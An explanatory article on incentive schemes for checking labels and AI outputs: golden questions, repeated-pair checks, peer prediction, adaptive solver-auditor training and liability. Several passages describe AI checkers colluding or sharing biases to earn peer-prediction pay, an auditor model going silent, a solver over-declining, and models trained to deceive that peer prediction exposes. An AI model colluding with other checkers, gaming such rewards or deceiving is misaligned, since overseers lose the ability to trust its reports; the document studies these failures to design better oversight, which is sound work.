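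Liu and colleagues prove that the variance of the pass-or-fail result falls only in proportion to 1/√(n log n), where n is the number of golden questions. This variance reflects the risk that a labeller who works as carefully as the developer wants still loses the bonus. People who dislike risk need extra pay to accept it, so the same rate limits how much worse off the developer is than if it could observe care directly. Going from 25 golden questions to 100 reduces that limit by about 58%.

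The developer's loss falls faster when pay is proportional to measured quality. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a companion paper, shows that the loss then falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of questions, so quadrupling the questions cuts it by 75%. These rates apply to large numbers of questions, so a developer with only 25 can't use them to determine which payment rule is better.

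The theory also suggests that golden questions should have clear answers, so that careful labellers pass them, and should look like ordinary items, so that labellers can't recognise them and take care only on those. Liu and colleagues pick the pairs of responses on which a reward model is most confident. In most of the six preference datasets they tried, the reward model agreed with the recorded label for more than 90% of these pairs when they were limited to the most confident tenth.

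Golden questions need clear answers, so they also tend to be easy. Wu found that errors on close calls do the most damage to a reward model, and golden questions can't test for those errors. A labeller who reads just enough to settle the obvious cases and guesses on the others will pass.

Liu and colleagues tried golden questions on 90 people recruited through Prolific, a website for paid surveys. Each person judged nine pairs of responses, two of which were golden. Those who got both golden questions right earned a bonus worth half the base payment. Half the participants saw golden questions that looked like the other seven. The other half saw the same two questions with an instruction to select a particular response.

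| Golden questions | Accuracy on the other seven pairs, people who got both golden questions right | Accuracy on the other seven pairs, people who missed at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Looked ordinary | 92.2% | 81.1% |
| Included an instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% |

The gap was 11 points with ordinary-looking questions and 7 with instructions. With 45 people in each half, chance could easily produce that 4-point difference. Everyone could earn the same bonus, so the experiment can show that golden questions help to identify careful labellers, but not that the bonus made anyone more careful. Beck and colleagues did compare people with and without a bonus, and found no meaningful effect.

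Two golden questions are also too few for real use, because someone who picks at random gets both right 25% of the time. With ten questions, the chance of getting them all right falls to about 0.1%. Liu and colleagues recommend between a few tens and a hundred.

### Asking an expert, or asking the same person twice

When preference pairs have no clear right answer, a developer can have an expert relabel a sample and count how often the expert and the labeller agree. In a companion paper, Liu and colleagues calculate how many pairs an ideal test would need to tell a fully careful labeller from one who guesses on 10–20% of pairs. For three of the four datasets they examined, the test would need between 100 and 500 pairs per labeller. If each labeller produces 1,000 labels a week and the developer assesses them weekly, experts would have to relabel 10–50% of the work, which could remove much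 of the benefit of using separate labellers.

Liu and colleagues propose a self-consistency check instead. The developer shows the labeller some pairs twice and counts how often the two labels match. A careful labeller usually makes the same choice again, while someone who guesses does so only half the time.

Showing labellers the same pair twice can take far fewer checks than comparing their answers with an expert's. When 70% of people prefer the same response in each pair, a careful labeller agrees with a careful expert only 58% of the time, and a labeller who guesses on a fifth of the pairs agrees 56.4% of the time. Telling the two labellers apart, with a 5% risk of error in each direction, takes about 10,000 expert checks. If careful labellers repeat their own choice 95% of the time, the one who guesses on a fifth of the pairs does so 86% of the time, and about 110 repeated pairs are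 enough. At $1 a label, that costs $110. The gap between the two methods is smaller in real datasets, which include many clearer pairs.

However, the check misses labellers with a consistent bias. The calculation assumes that careless labels are chosen at random, but someone who always picks the longer response will pass perfectly without reading either one. Contractors who paste every pair into a chatbot may pass too. The check does catch labellers who make random errors, but those errors do relatively little harm in training. To detect a preference for length, the developer still needs some expert labels on pairs where the shorter response is clearly better.

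### Paying checkers for informative agreement

Peer prediction pays a checker according to how much their report helps to predict another checker's report on the same item, so it needs neither an answer key nor an expert. A checker who reads an answer carefully learns something about what other careful readers will conclude, but blanket approvals provide no such information.

Suppose 20% of answers are wrong, and two careful checkers each judge an answer correctly 90% of the time, independently of each other. Each then reports "wrong" on 26% of the answers. If the first checker reports "wrong", the chance that the second does too rises to 65%. A common rule pays the first checker the logarithm of the ratio between those two chances, ln(0.65/0.26) = 0.92. Applying the rule to each combination of reports gives these payments:

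| First checker's report | Second checker reports "wrong" | Second checker reports "right" |
|---|---|---|
| "Wrong" | +0.92 | −0.76 |
| "Right" | −0.76 | +0.17 |

Checkers earn more for agreeing that an answer is wrong because that agreement is less likely to happen by chance. A careful checker earns 0.13 per item on average, while one who approves everything loses 0.07. The developer can multiply all the payments by the same number until careful work earns enough to justify the effort of reading.

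Two dishonest checkers could agree to flag the longest 26% of answers without reading any. Their reports would always match and they would flag the usual share of answers, so each would earn 0.37 per item, nearly three times the pay for honest work. Two AI checkers that both distrusted long answers could earn the same amount without colluding. This weakness is serious because Hossain and colleagues found that leading models often make the same mistakes.

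Zhao and colleagues use peer prediction to escape the verifier's dilemma, in which verifiers stop checking because nobody cheats. Their system plants harmless "flags" in some of the work, and two verifiers independently report what they find. A payment table based on both reports is designed to meet three conditions:

- a verifier who checks and reports honestly expects to earn more than the cost of checking
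- a verifier who checks but misreports expects to lose money
- a verifier who doesn't check expects to lose money

They prove that such a table exists if each possible finding gives a verifier different information about what the other will report, and if verifiers never mistake honest work for cheating. For example, suppose 20% of the work contains a flag, each verifier finds 90% of the flags in the work they check, and each check costs 1. Leaving aside reports of cheating, the system could pay 2 when the reports match, charge 1 for reporting a flag the other verifier didn't, and charge 11 for missing a flag the other reported. Honest checking then earns about 0.71 per item after costs, while approving everything unread loses 0.34.

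The charge of 11 is practical on a blockchain, which can deduct penalties automatically, but few labellers would accept it. The table also fails if both verifiers approve everything, since each then gets 2 per item for no work. In larger groups, Zhao and colleagues average each verifier's payments over all the others, which protects against a small share of dishonest ones. In the example, once more than about 40% of the others approve everything without reading it, joining them pays better than checking. A developer that planted the flags itself can more simply penalise every verifier who misses one, because it knows where they are.

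*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) tested peer prediction on AI models. Several models answer the same question. A separate scoring model, which can be much smaller, estimates how likely each answer is before and after seeing one of the others. An answer gets a high score if it makes the other models' answers easier to predict.

In one experiment, researchers first trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. To repair it, they had four copies of Llama answer questions, with one copy told to deceive, and scored the answers by peer prediction. Training on 120,000 pairs of high- and low-scoring answers recovered most of the lost accuracy, although the scoring model had only 135 million parameters. Training on the verdicts of an ordinary AI judge with 7 billion parameters worked less well.

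In separate tests, AI judges did worse than guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked when the size gap was more than 100 times. Peer prediction uses more compute, taking 20–80 GPU-hours to compare two models on about 37,000 questions. An ordinary AI judge takes 10–30 GPU-hours to evaluate one model.

In the training experiment, however, only one of the four copies had instructions to deceive, and the proofs by Qiu and colleagues don't cover collusion. The training also had little effect on Llama models that had not been made deceptive. We would expect this if copies of a model share mistakes, because one copy's mistake then helps to predict the others'. The results are good evidence that peer prediction can expose a deceptive minority, but little reason to expect it to correct errors that all the models make.

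### Changing the rewards during training

For AI checkers, the developer can adjust the rewards as training proceeds. Agarwal and colleagues tried this with two copies of a 7-billion-parameter coding model. One copy, the solver, either wrote a program or declined the problem. The other, the auditor, read the program and either wrote one test that it predicted the program would fail or declined to object.

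In each of 80 rounds, a controller picked one of eight sets of rewards. The solver trained on those rewards first and the auditor trained on them second, then the controller measured the results on separate problems. It favoured the sets that had recently worked well but kept trying the others. The table shows the share of all samples in which the solver submitted a wrong program.

| Training | Wrong programs |
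|---|---|
| None | 61.9% |
| Adaptive rewards | 28.6% |
| Fixed default rewards | 59.8% |
| Fixed rewards of 0 or 1 | 60.8% |
| Solver trained without an auditor | 62.2% |

Each result comes from a single training run. The solver with adaptive rewards avoided many wrong programs by declining problems, and it mostly declined ones it would have failed. When forced to attempt every problem, it failed 86% of those it would have declined, compared with 58% of all problems. But a solver trained alone, with a small reward for declining, declined too often. It declined 97.5% of problems and so submitted hardly any wrong programs.

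On 400 problems from another benchmark, LiveCodeBench, the adaptively trained solver submitted wrong programs 56.75% of the time, compared with 84% for the one trained on rewards of 0 or 1. But it solved fewer problems overall, and its total score was lower than the untrained model's. The total score was lower partly because a declined problem scores only 0.1, while a wrong program that the auditor catches scores 0.5. A developer that preferred a declined problem to a caught mistake might rank the systems differently.

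It is also unclear how much the controller's choices contributed. It used each set of rewards between 8 and 11 times, and its final estimates of their value ranged only from 0.260 to 0.278. Switching between rewards may have helped more than finding good ones, for example by keeping the solver and auditor from settling into poor strategies. A run that switched at random would test this. Later training of the auditor didn't clearly help either, since the final solver scored 0.286 with the auditor from round 22 and 0.213 with the final one.

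With the fixed default rewards, the auditor declined to object 99.7% of the time midway through training. Agarwal and colleagues explain this with the theory of the solver–auditor game, arguing that correct programs had become common and auditing was no longer worthwhile. But about 60% of the solver's samples on the held-out problems were still wrong programs at the end of training. The auditor may instead have stayed silent because it had trouble writing valid tests. A catch earned a reward of 1, an invalid test brought a penalty of 2, and staying silent about a wrong program brought no penalty.

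Agarwal and colleagues propose sending a judge every flagged answer and a random share of the others, and penalising the auditor for errors the judge finds in answers it passed, so that the auditor has a reason not to stay silent. If the judge reviews 5% of unflagged answers and 2% of answers are wrong, the judge will find about 10 errors in every 10,000 answers passed by an auditor that never objects. The penalty must be large enough to deter silence at that rate.

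Good auditing doesn't guarantee good repairs. In another test, the solver could revise its programs after seeing the auditor's objections. The adaptively trained solver fixed 10 programs and broke 13, while the one trained on rewards of 0 or 1 fixed 15 and broke 4. Training had rewarded the auditor for catching errors but had not rewarded either model for a successful revision.

### Costs and rewards compared

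The designs suit different overseers, and most of them reward something other than repairing a natural error.

| Design | Whom it motivates | Main cost | What earns the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentinel tasks | Labellers | Bonuses, and preparing wrong suggestions | Correcting planted errors |
| Golden questions | Labellers | Bonuses, and finding items with clear answers | Answering known items correctly |
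| Self-consistency checks | Labellers | A second label for each repeated item | Giving the same label twice |
| Peer prediction | Labellers, AI checkers or the policy | A second report, or extra computing time | Helping to predict another report |
| Adaptive rewards | The policy and its AI checker | About 60 GPU-hours for the main run | Correct work and, for the checker, catches |

For factual labels, sentinel tasks come closest to rewarding repair, because a worker can't tell which errors are planted and has to correct the natural ones too. The developer can also use them to estimate how many errors remain. If workers correct half of the planted errors and 48 natural ones, about 48 more natural errors probably remain, provided both kinds are equally hard to find. The developer must then decide whether to pay for another round of checking.

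### Liability and outside audit

A developer that bears little of the harm from its errors has little reason to adopt any of these designs. Catalini, Hui and Wu favour strict liability, which would make the developer pay for the harm it causes whether or not it was careless.

Liability is a weaker incentive when victims seldom win compensation. Suppose a $1 check prevents $1.50 of harm on average, and the developer would bear a tenth of that harm. If victims recover only a fifth of the rest, the check saves the developer $0.42, so it isn't worth making. Becker's reasoning suggests setting damages at five times the harm, but a small firm may be unable to pay them, which is one argument for compulsory insurance.

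A court would also have trouble tracing a harmful answer back to particular labels, because developers pool each labeller's work with labels from other people and AI models. Liu and colleagues note that this pooling prevents developers from judging one labeller by how well the final model performs.

For known errors, the legal standard matters as much as the size of the damages. If a developer were liable only for errors it knew about, it could reduce its liability by not looking for them. Under strict liability, ignorance would be no defense, although a record of an unrepaired error might still help a victim prove their case.

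The inspection game gives a reason to doubt that heavier penalties reduce violations, because it predicts that inspectors will respond by inspecting less. Agarwal and colleagues cite laboratory experiments in which heavier punishment did lead to less inspection, but offenders responded to penalties more than the theory predicts. This is mildly encouraging for liability, though companies may respond differently from people in a laboratory.

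An outside auditor can measure ordinary label errors fairly cheaply. Rereading 300 randomly chosen labels would cost $3,000 at $10 a label, and would estimate a 5% error rate to within about 2.5 percentage points. Looking for exploitable errors would cost more, because the auditor would need to see what the policy produced during training and how the verifier scored it.

Outside auditors may also gain by not checking. Agarwal and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Bova and colleagues that found declining incentives for vigilance in AI auditing markets. An auditor that the developer chooses and pays may fear losing the contract if it reports too many problems.

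Planted errors could also help here, since the same paper cites a proof by Rahman that occasional deliberate violations can keep a monitor honest. A regulator might hide 20 known errors among the 300 labels. An auditor who normally catches 60% of errors would almost never miss all 20, so a clean report would almost certainly mean the auditor hadn't read the labels.

The developer would still decide whether to fix what the auditor found. Like a financial auditor, an AI auditor could ask for the developer's reasons. It could then publish those reasons and the number of reported errors left uncorrected, so that insurers and customers could judge whether the repairs would have cost more than they were worth.
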